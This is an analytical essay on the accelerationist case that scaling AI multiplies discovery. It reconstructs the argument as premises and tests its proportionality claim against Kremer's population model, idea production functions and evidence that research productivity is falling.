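# The accelerationist argument that scaling intelligence drives civilisational progress, and its critics

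## The argument, its premises and who holds them

Accelerationism, in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development, especially of AI. Its supporters expect enormous numbers of AI systems to do the work of scientists and engineers. They believe the resulting discoveries will cure diseases and make most goods cheap, so companies should build AI as fast as they can. Some supporters add that more intelligence is good in itself, whether people or machines have it. Among the critics, some economists doubt that discovery keeps pace with the number of researchers, and some philosophers reject the moral premises. Safety-minded critics accept that AI may become very capable but doubt that it will be safe or beneficial by default.

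The best-known movement of this kind is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", founded it in 2022 with the pseudonymous Bayeslord and others. The name is a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI. E/acc supporters often call such people "doomers" or "decels".

### From Nick Land to the manifestos

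In the 1970s the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari speculated that capitalism contains liberating forces that radicals could push further instead of resisting. Nick Land, an English philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, took up the idea but dropped the hope of liberation, at least for humans. The British theorist Benjamin Noys, a critic of the tendency, named it accelerationism, a term he borrowed from the science fiction writer Roger Zelazny. Land describes the history of capitalism as that of a machine intelligence assembling itself out of human resources. An essay on the site of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, quotes his prediction that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" and says that, for Land, whether this is good or bad is beside the point.

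Verdon and Bayeslord turned that forecast into advice in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy, and they present life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of that tendency. They conclude that people should help the process along. The Foundation for American Innovation essay attributes to them the further view that superhuman AI is inevitable. If it is, urging people to help makes sense only if they can affect how soon it arrives.

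In the practical half of the notes, Verdon and Bayeslord argue against regulation. They say that officials who intervene in an economy rely on crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe. They add that information decays as it moves up the hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spoils everything below. In their view, competition among many different experiments finds useful technologies better than any plan. In support they cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which they state as saying that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The theorem concerns inherited differences among organisms, so applying it to companies and technologies is an analogy. Fitness in a market also means roughly the ability to earn money, which leaves out harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

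Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought such ideas to a larger audience. On 6 June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words. Guzman described it in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023) as a call for people to stop "freaking out" about AI. In the text on the firm's site, a16z, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He likens the campaign for AI regulation to an alliance of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere reformers give cover to businesses that profit from the rules. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a US banking law that in his telling left the big banks bigger. He grants that exposing motives is not enough and that he has to answer the arguments themselves, starting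 with the fear that AI will kill everyone.

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed on 16 October and defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the way technology and markets feed each other, and lists Land, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. But he does not adopt Land's forecast, and says instead that the machine works for people, who will always be its masters. He states this as a belief and describes no mechanism that would keep it true of machines more intelligent than their owners.

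The manifesto ends with a list of enemies, in which Andreessen describes a "demoralization campaign" conducted under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Meyer (2023), a *Fortune* columnist, shared the wish for abundance but objected to this part in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. He argued that risk management and ethics help a society choose its route to abundance and need not prevent it. He also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, where Andreessen says lives are at stake.

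Andreessen's firm has not disowned the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recorded conversation about it. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, proposes giving everyone access to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He writes that the long-term answer to risks from new discoveries is "to accelerate scientific progress, not slow it down", and warns that a policy that delays American model releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

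Zuckerberg also wants checks on speed. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can secure critical systems before release. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for its models. He accepts that taking more time may be safer when American companies lead by more than a few months. His position overlaps with accelerationism but does not go as far as its most sweeping forms.

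### The argument in numbered premises

These authors write in slogans, notes and policy proposals, and none of them sets the argument out step by step. In order, the steps are:

1. AI makes highly intelligent work copyable. A company that has trained one capable model can run many instances of it, that is, many copies at the same time.
2. The rate of discovery rises in proportion to the number of these instances.
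3. Discoveries become progress.
4. The gains outweigh the harms.

People should therefore accelerate AI. A separate premise leads to the same conclusion by another road:

5. Intelligence is good in itself, whoever or whatever has it.

Assessing the argument requires distinguishing intelligence, capability, discovery and progress, which people conflate in everyday speech. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. It can serve very different goals, so one gifted chemist may work on an antibiotic while an equally gifted one works on a nerve agent. A capability is something an AI system can do, as shown by tests or use. A model that does well in exams across the sciences may still be unable to design a molecule that kills a resistant bacterium, in which case it lacks that capability, however intelligent it seems. A discovery is a new and correct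 piece of knowledge or a working invention, such as a molecule that kills the bacterium. A paper that wrongly reports such a molecule is not a discovery. Progress is a lasting improvement in how well lives go. In this example, it begins when patients get the drug and fewer of them die, year after year.

The antibiotic has instrumental value, because it is good for what it brings about. Freedom from pain has intrinsic value on most accounts, because people have reason to want it for its own sake. Intelligence has instrumental value in the argument from premises 1 to 4 and intrinsic value in premise 5.

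Premise 2 is a stronger claim than it looks, because it requires strict proportionality. If 1,000 instances make ten discoveries a month, 2,000 must make twenty and 10,000 must make a hundred. A weaker claim, that each additional thousand instances contributes something, would still give a reason to build AI. But it would leave the size of the gain unknown, and premise 4 depends on that size because it compares the gain with the harms.

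To support acceleration, premise 4 must be that a world that builds AI quickly is better than one that builds it more slowly, not just that a world with AI is better than one without it. Someone may expect AI to do far more good than harm and still think a year's delay would be worthwhile if engineers used it to make the systems safer.

Premise 5 can give a reason to build more intelligence even if premise 3 fails. If a million instances prove theorems that nobody ever reads and that make no life better, there is discovery without progress, and the instrumental argument fails. But if intelligence is good in itself, a world with those million minds contains more of something good than a world without them. That is a reason to build them, though not a sufficient one, because a person who values intelligence may also value other things, such as human survival, and must weigh them against it.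 The intrinsic argument therefore does not depend on premises 2 and 3, but it needs its own version of premise 4 unless its defender holds that only intelligence matters.

### Who accepts which premise

Several of these authors run or fund AI companies. Andreessen's firm invests in them, Verdon founded the computing start-up Extropic, and Zuckerberg controls Meta. They stand to gain if people accept the argument, so their premises deserve careful checking rather than dismissal unread.

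Premise 1 is the least disputed, and its supporters usually argue for it in terms of cost. *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in its subtitle that human intelligence is expensive and artificial intelligence is cheap, so it makes sense to use AI on problems such as climate change. Andreessen wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter". Zuckerberg points out in Meta's essay that computing power will remain finite however intelligent AI becomes, and that every use of it displaces some other use. Copies of a model are cheap compared with trained people, then, but only a limited number can run at any given time.

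The manifestos are vaguer about premise 2 than the argument requires. Andreessen follows the economist Julian Simon in holding that more people bring more new ideas, and he would like the world population to reach 50 billion or more. He also expects intelligent machines to produce a "geometric expansion" of what humans can do. Neither claim includes a ratio of minds to discoveries. Zuckerberg says the number of valuable things superintelligence can invent is unlimited, which describes the eventual total but not the rate. Verdon and Bayeslord do not count researchers at all. Strict proportionality is therefore a more precise reconstruction of the popular promise that many AI systems in parallel will multiply discovery, rather than any one author's stated doctrine.

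Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts a qualified form of premise 2. He expects large numbers of very capable AI systems to greatly speed up biology, but within limits set by other inputs. Readers sometimes group him with the accelerationists because his hopes for AI resemble theirs, but he rejects unrestrained speed and does not draw their conclusion.

Andreessen comes close to making premise 3 true by definition. "We believe growth is progress", he writes in the manifesto, and he names only three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, so technology is the only source that can last. If progress means better lives, however, the claim that growth brings progress needs evidence. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only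 about 2 per cent of the value their technologies create, while the other 98 per cent goes to the rest of society. This is strong evidence against the idea that inventions enrich only their owners, but it concerns how the benefits are shared and does not measure the harm a technology may do.

Others accept premise 3 with conditions. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* credits 250 years of science and enterprise with raising life expectancy from 30 to 75 and calls for much more technology, but also asks "to what end?" Zuckerberg argues that the same capability can leave society better or worse off, depending on how many people can direct it. In his example, a superintelligent lawyer would corrupt the courts if only one person had one, but make them fairer if everybody did.

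Those who urge speed accept premise 4 for different reasons. Andreessen holds that slowing AI costs lives and that more technology can solve any material problem, including the problems technology creates. If he is right, harms are temporary and gains accumulate. The claim is plausible for smog or unsafe cars, which later inventions made less harmful, but much less plausible for a harm that leaves nobody to repair it. Meyer made a version of this objection when he asked about the lives AI could end. Zuckerberg bases premise 4 on a balance of power in which many people's AI systems check one another. He also says companies should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour.

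Andreessen and Verdon differ on premise 5. Andreessen, who calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress", values it only as a means of benefiting people. Verdon makes that kind of argument too, but he also makes one that doesn't depend on benefits to people. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* warns that a static civilisation would forgo huge benefits. In the same paper, Verdon and Bayeslord disclaim any particular loyalty to biological life and look forward to the spread of intelligence in other forms. The difference would matter most if AI began to displace people. Andreessen would then lose his reason to accelerate, because his case requires machines to serve humanity, while Verdon's second argument could still hold.

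It is uncertain how many e/acc supporters would follow Verdon that far. The Foundation for American Innovation essay, whose author professes a philosophical affinity with the movement but also takes the risk of extinction seriously, suggests that most are ordinary techno-optimists. They use the label to say that AI will be a tool for humanity, which commits them to premises 3 and 4 but not premise 5.

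## Why more minds should mean more discoveries

The case for premises 1 and 2 starts with people because they are the only researchers with a long record. The economist Julian Simon, whom Andreessen follows here, called people the ultimate resource and argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. In *More people, more ideas*, Collins accepts that returns may diminish but points out that a hundred people must have more ideas than one. This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which the economist Michael Kremer tried to estimate with a model that covers a million years of human history.

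### Kremer's model of population and technology

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the observation that technology is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Designing a plough takes the same work whether a hundred farmers use it or a hundred million, but a population of a hundred million is far more likely to include someone who designs one.

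In the model, output Y (mostly food, for most of history) depends on the level of technology, A, and the number of people, p:

Y = A × p^α

Land does not appear because its amount is fixed. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person, Y/p, therefore falls as the population grows unless technology improves.

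Kremer then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population presses against the food supply. Above some level of income, ȳ, the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. It therefore settles where income equals ȳ:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, a value Kremer uses, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology lets the same land support eight times as many people.

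Simon's idea enters at the next step. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that inventions raise technology by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. If g stands for research productivity per person, then:

growth rate of technology = g × p

Twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast. Since technology limits population, population growth must speed up as well:

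growth rate of population = g × p/(1−α)

Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling of a population takes the same time, but in Kremer's model each doubling takes half as long as the last. If that continued indefinitely, the population would become infinite on a specific date. Heinz von Foerster and two fellow electrical engineers fitted a similar equation to population data in 1960 and, presumably as a joke, put the date at Friday 13 November 2026.

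Kremer avoids this result by letting population respond to income with a delay. In his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and richer parents have fewer children. World population growth did peak at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fall.

One objection is that India and China had huge populations for centuries but were still poor in the twentieth century. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, so a country's technology depends on inventors everywhere. Belgium, for example, is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. He also considers a version of the model in which people invent more as their incomes rise, so a poor country with many people may invent little.

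### Two tests of the model

Kremer first tested the model on world population, using 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, about 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Across all 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and differences in population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the first figure hardly changed, but the second fell to 62 per cent.

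Both population and its growth rate rose through most of history, so the correlation between them could have another cause. Technology may have accelerated by itself, with population following. Kremer calculates that, to fit the historical pattern, each doubling of technology would then have to raise technology's growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

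In his other test, Kremer treated the end of the last Ice Age as a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised sea levels, flooding land bridges and nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by about 1500, shortly after Columbus restored contact. The table gives Kremer's figures for the four regions still inhabited by then.

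| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World led, and the Americas came next, with the cities, farming and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population made no difference, the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one in 120 counting Flinders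 Island.

Still, these are only five cases, and a large landmass has other advantages. It usually has more wild plant and animal species to domesticate, for instance, which would produce the same ranking. The numerical fit is also poor in places. To match the Old World's density, Kremer needs a value for research productivity more than six times the one that world population growth suggests, and even then the model gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre instead of 0.36. He calls the assumptions behind this calculation "heroic".

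The population data are weak too. Before about 200 BC they come from archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses. Kremer's main series has 7 million people in 4000 BC, while a series by Edward Deevey, which he uses as a check, has 86.5 million. Deevey's figures give almost the same overall slope, but much of that agreement comes from the large modern populations in both series. In Deevey's series, population rose sixteenfold between 8000 and 4000 BC, or about 0.07 per cent a year, and growth then slowed to about 0.01 per cent, whereas the model implies that it should have sped up. The figure of 14 million for the Americas is also at the low end of the estimates, although a higher one would not change the ranking.

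Later research adds less independent support than it might seem to, because DeLong (1998), Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) and Hanson (2000) all reused Kremer's population figures or drew on some of the same sources. DeLong notes that most long-run estimates agree closely, but that this doesn't make them correct.

Even with these doubts, population growth clearly accelerated enormously over human history, and a link between the number of people and the pace of invention is a good explanation. The data are too rough to establish the exact ratio between the two. Kremer uses a more general formula that allows for duplicated effort, and concludes that technological change must rise at least in rough proportion to population. This conclusion covers whole populations over thousands of years. He warns that differences in institutions often matter more than population over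 shorter periods, and that readers should not take his model as a call for more people.

### Research as a search

Kremer attributes the recent slowdown in population growth to richer people choosing to have fewer children, which gives accelerationists their best reason to think AI would change things. But an AI company that earns more money can buy more chips and run more instances, so the number of minds could again grow along with technology. If each instance also invented as much as a person, growth could accelerate in the way Kremer's simple model describes.

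Verdon thinks more minds lead to more discoveries, but he doesn't believe in the most dramatic version of the result. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls civilisation's collective research "a search algorithm" and says that more points in the search let people explore more new ways of thinking. Similarly, one hiker looking for the highest peak in thick fog may climb a small hill and stop there, but a thousand hikers who start in different places are much more likely to find the peak.

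Adding searchers can make a discovery more likely without making it proportionally more likely. Suppose each searcher independently has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent with 100 searchers and about 87 per cent with 200, well short of double. Searchers who spread out over many unsolved problems would do better, since fewer of them would find the same answer.

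Searchers also need to start in different places. A thousand copies of one AI model given the same question may try similar approaches. Verdon argues for variety, and wants hackers, graduate students and children in basements to have AI systems and contribute to the search. His argument supports wide access to AI more directly than it supports running millions of copies of one company's model.

In the same interview, Verdon doubts there will be a fast take-off, a sudden leap in AI capability. He rejects a "hyperbolic singularity", in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does in Kremer's simple equation. He instead expects "one big exponential", because successful research attracts more people, resources and intelligence, which produce more success. Exponential growth remains finite at any given date, but it can still transform a society.

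### A country of geniuses

Amodei makes the most detailed case for AI as a source of discoveries in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. Such a model can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment.

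For premise 1, the most important part of the definition is that the model can be copied. Training a large model takes an enormous number of chips, which the company can then use to run it. Amodei expects these chips to run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on separate problems or collaborate as human colleagues do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

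Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and said that such AI could be one to two years away or considerably further off. In the same essay, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He meant this partly as a warning, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

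In the 2024 essay Amodei applies the idea to biology. He believes that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that with "a lot more talented, creative researchers" the rate of such discoveries could rise tenfold or more, and he gives several reasons of varying strength.

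Amodei argues that a tiny number of researchers make most major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search. Luck alone is a poor explanation. If 100 major discoveries fell at random on 100,000 equally able biologists, the chance that any of them would make two is only about 5 per cent. But repeated success can also come from advantage. A scientist who makes one famous discovery usually gets more money, a bigger laboratory and better students, and any of these may lead to the next one. Telling skill from advantage would require comparing equally able scientists with unequal resources, which Amodei does not do.

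If the best scientists succeed because of skill, that supports copying AI more than hiring people. A university that doubles its staff cannot expect to double its number of outstanding scientists, because they are rare, whereas a company with one outstanding AI scientist could run a million copies of it. But this only helps if the model has whatever makes the best scientists succeed, which may be judgement about which questions to ask rather than the ability to answer difficult ones. And if their success comes mainly from advantage, the copies will need laboratories and money as well as intelligence.

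Amodei also argues that scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. He says biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a natural part of the bacterial immune system, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes. This is good evidence that useful facts can go unused, but it relies on hindsight. In the 1980s biologists had seen only a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They linked it to immunity in the 2000s, after other researchers had sequenced enough viral DNA to reveal the match. A brilliant AI in 1990 would have lacked some of that evidence. In his other example, the long neglect of mRNA vaccines, somebody had the idea but other scientists did not support it. More thinkers would help there only if they also changed who gets support.

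He adds that successful projects are often cheap or began as afterthoughts, so ingenuity must matter more than money. Some do fit this pattern, but people remember the cheap project that succeeded and forget the thousands that failed. Genome sequencing, which is on his own list, needed large public programmes. His point is also in some tension with the argument from skill, because if discoveries often come from work that even their makers thought unpromising, luck has a larger role than he suggests. Luck would still be a reason to run more instances, since more attempts give more chances.

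The last reason is the most relevant to the number of instances. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, but Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He estimates that hundreds remain to be made. This is consistent with his other numbers, since ten discoveries a year for five to ten years would use up only 50 to 100 of them. But at a hundred a year, a few hundred would last only a few years unless new discoveries made others possible. The discoveries on his list are also less independent than they look, as CRISPR's reliance on sequencing shows.

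These arguments make a large gain plausible but do not establish a tenfold one, a figure Amodei presents as a guess. He predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. He argues that experiments take time and that some must follow others. He also refers to "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence", meaning that further intelligence helps less once other inputs, such as data, limit progress.

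### From intelligent people to an intelligent society

Andreessen draws a broader conclusion from evidence about individuals. In a June 2023 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), he writes that social science's most validated conclusion is that human intelligence improves "a very broad range of life outcomes." In his manifesto, he adds that smart societies also outperform less smart ones and concludes, "Intelligence makes everything better."

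Greater intelligence can help one person without benefiting society as a whole. Suppose a medical school has 100 places and admits the applicants with the highest test scores. A more intelligent applicant has a better chance of getting in, but if every applicant became equally more intelligent, the school would still admit 100. Part of the link between intelligence and income may work like this, because people compete for a limited number of good jobs. But intelligence can also help people without putting others at a disadvantage. If everyone understood their prescriptions better, fewer people would take the wrong dose.

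Individual success can also understate what intelligence is worth to society. A scientist who develops a vaccine may earn a good salary, but society gains far more because millions of people avoid a disease. Studies of individual success therefore cannot show how much a society would gain from more intelligence.

Comparing societies would be more relevant, but Andreessen names no study, and such comparisons are hard to interpret. Rich countries can afford good food and schools, which raise test scores, so some of the intelligence that he credits for a country's wealth may be a result of it. His better argument, also in the 2023 essay, is that people have historically used intelligence to create science, mathematics and technology. This argument concerns the achievements of whole societies, as premise 2 requires, but it gives no ratio.

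Studies of human success also don't show who will benefit from AI. Intelligent people usually use their ability to improve their own lives, but whoever directs an intelligent machine can use it for other purposes.

### More, faster or smarter

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect could be if premise 2 were strictly true. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher working full time. If every instance can do a researcher's whole job, then:

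researcher-equivalents = number of instances × speed relative to a human

If the world has 10 million full-time researchers, a round number assumed for illustration, one million AI instances working at 10 times human speed would add the equivalent of another 10 million, doubling the total. Five million instances at 100 times human speed would add the equivalent of 500 million, making the total 51 times what it is now. If discoveries rose in strict proportion to researchers, there would be twice as many in the first case and 51 times as many in the second. Both cases fit Amodei's definition, and his tenfold guess lies between the two results.

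The calculation leaves out some advantages of AI, such as longer working hours. Instances can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person may work 40, which would multiply their contribution by about four. But the calculation also generously assumes that each instance can do a researcher's whole job. An instance might read papers and write code well but be unable to tell which experiment is worth running. Amodei also bases his speed range on reading and writing. He says that existing AI systems read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, but that speed does not make a laboratory culture grow any faster.

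Multiplying the number of instances by their speed also hides a difference between the two. A million instances at human speed and 10,000 at 100 times human speed both come to a million researcher-equivalents, but they suit different work. The million would be better at checking a million separate chemical designs, while the 10,000 would be better at a long proof in which every step depends on the one before. Adding instances does little to shorten such a proof, but each of the faster ones could do a year's thinking in less than four days.

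The value of smarter instances can't always be expressed as a number of ordinary researchers. A thousand people who can't follow a proof will not find the mistake in it, however long they work, while one good mathematician may find it in an afternoon. Measuring in researcher-equivalents can therefore understate the value of greater intelligence on the hardest problems and overstate it on routine ones, where an average researcher would do just as well.

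Kremer's evidence is about the number of minds, since people in 1500 thought no faster than their ancestors in 10,000 BC. It isn't evidence of what a hundredfold increase in speed would do. Amodei's point that a few people make most discoveries is about the quality of minds, while his point about independent discoveries is about their number. The effects that Kremer and Amodei describe can't simply be multiplied together.

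Of these authors, only Kremer states strict proportionality, as a simplifying assumption about human populations, long before anyone could run copies of a capable AI. Amodei expects a large gain with diminishing returns. The weaker claim, that many capable instances would add substantially to discovery, has much better support.

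## Whether discovery is proportional to the number of researchers

Economists examine claims like premise 2 with an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of discovery from the number of researchers and the knowledge they have already reached. The American economist Charles Jones published the best-known version in 1995. One common way to write it is:

growth rate of knowledge = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

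S is the number of researchers, A is the level of knowledge and α is a constant. Knowledge has no natural unit, so economists measure A by its effects, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip or the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes knowledge grow twice as fast. If it is less than 1, added researchers partly repeat one another's work, as when two laboratories race to the same result. The exponent β is the difficulty parameter. If β is above zero, each percentage gain in knowledge takes more work than the last, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. In Kremer's simple model, λ is 1 and β is zero, so each percentage gain takes the same amount of work.

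Premise 2 requires λ to be 1. Suppose companies run enough AI instances to raise S a thousandfold. The growth rate of knowledge would immediately rise 1,000-fold if λ is 1, about 178-fold if λ is 0.75, and about 32-fold if λ is 0.5. Even a 32-fold increase would be enormous, so accelerationists could give up strict proportionality and still expect a great deal of discovery at first.

How long the jump lasts depends on β. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, an estimate for the United States, then each time A doubles, the country needs about 8.6 times as many researchers (2^3.1) to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. After a permanent thousandfold rise in S, growth jumps and then slows as A rises. In the long run, A is only about 9 times what it would have been, because 1,000^(1/3.1) is about 9. Growth stays faster permanently only if β is zero or less, or if the number of researchers never stops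 rising.

Most of the gain comes early. If knowledge was growing by 1 per cent a year before the jump, it triples in the first year after it, which is more than a century of progress at the old rate. After ten years it has risen a little more than sixfold, and its growth has fallen to about 3 per cent a year. An accelerationist could reasonably be satisfied with that, but the result assumes that λ is 1 and that research requires only thinking.

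### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated β by comparing growth with research effort. It divided research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers, then divided the growth rate of some output by that number to get research productivity. If ideas were no harder to find than before, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant growth rate, and research productivity would stay the same.

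Their best example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. With λ at 1, this gives a β of about 0.2.

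The US economy as a whole looks much worse. The effective number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet productivity has grown no faster. Bloom and his co-authors calculate that research productivity fell by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years. Their β of 3.1 comes from these figures. *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find*, their VoxEU column for a general audience, describes the same pattern in corn and soybean yields and in treatments for heart disease and breast cancer.

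Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. The best circuits had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Doubling the 1972 count added 3,500 transistors, while doubling the 2022 count would add 114 billion, so researchers have become vastly more productive if we count the transistors they add. Percentages are probably the better guide to living standards, since a rich person needs a larger gain than a poor one to notice the same improvement. But someone who only wants to know whether researchers still make discoveries could reasonably prefer the count.

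Other critics accept the slowdown but think that Bloom and his co-authors have misidentified where it occurs. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms have obtained more patents per unit of research over the past four decades, but that firms' growth has declined after allowing for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that good ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, 3.1 overstates how hard discovery has become, which helps premise 2 but moves the difficulty to premise 3. The evidence is only suggestive, because firms can patent minor variations, so more patents need not mean more discoveries.

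The effective number of researchers is also only a rough measure. Chip companies spend some of their research money on reducing power use or making fewer faulty chips, and none of that work appears in a count of transistors. Objections like these could lower β considerably, but they would bring it to zero only if they accounted for nearly all of the 41-fold fall.

### Why the duplication parameter is hard to measure

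None of this settles λ, the parameter that premise 2 depends on. When knowledge and the number of researchers both grow steadily, S^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β. This means that:

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S = λ/β

Economists can observe the growth rates of researchers and knowledge, so they can estimate the ratio of λ to β but not either one alone. Bloom and his co-authors get a β of 3.1 by assuming that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, the same data give a β of 1.55. With either pair of values, a thousandfold rise in researchers eventually makes knowledge about 9 times higher, but the immediate acceleration is 1,000-fold if λ is 1 and 32-fold if λ is 0.5.

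Economists would need to see a field suddenly gain many researchers while everything else stayed the same to measure λ alone, and this rarely happens. Governments usually expand a field because they already expect results from it, and the new money pays for equipment as well as people.

A team led by Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposes a related experiment in which AI companies give their research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that this would be expensive, and that companies could use AI labour instead or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers.

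The uncertainty about λ matters less if the number of AI researchers keeps growing. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely on such growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues for preparation rather than speed. They estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5 per cent a year, and that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. They therefore expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in under ten years.

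With the parameters for the US economy, fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a lot of researchers but not an impossible number. A century of growth at 1 per cent a year multiplies knowledge by about 2.7. To achieve that in a decade with λ at 1, the number of researchers would have to rise tenfold at once and then another 22-fold over the ten years, reaching 220 times its present level. With λ at 0.5, it would have to reach 2,200 times that level. Five million AI instances working at 100 times human speed would bring the total to only 51 times its present level. But if AI labour kept growing at anything like its recent rate, it would pass both the 220-fold and 2,200-fold levels within a few years.

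### Copies of one model

Evidence about λ from human research may also be too favourable to AI, because instances of one model have identical training, whereas biologists have usually had different teachers and read different papers.

Suppose a discovery depends on the best of many independent tries, and the quality of the tries follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 1,000 tries is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Ten times as many tries therefore raise the expected margin above the mean by less than a fifth.

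Adding more copies helps less when the copies are similar. Suppose half the variance in the quality of their tries comes from something all the copies share, such as a gap in their training data. That shared part raises or lowers every try together, so making more tries doesn't improve it. The expected best of 10,000 tries drops to about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for slightly fewer than 200 independent tries.

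Adding researchers helps more with some kinds of problem. If only an idea at least four standard deviations above the mean will work, 1,000 independent tries have about a 3 per cent chance of producing one, and 10,000 have about a 27 per cent chance. The chance rises almost in proportion to the number of tries, as it may in fields where nearly every attempt fails and one success is enough. Some distributions also have more extreme values than the bell curve, so the best result can keep improving substantially with more tries. Instances that work on different problems don't duplicate one another's work. So λ probably varies across science.

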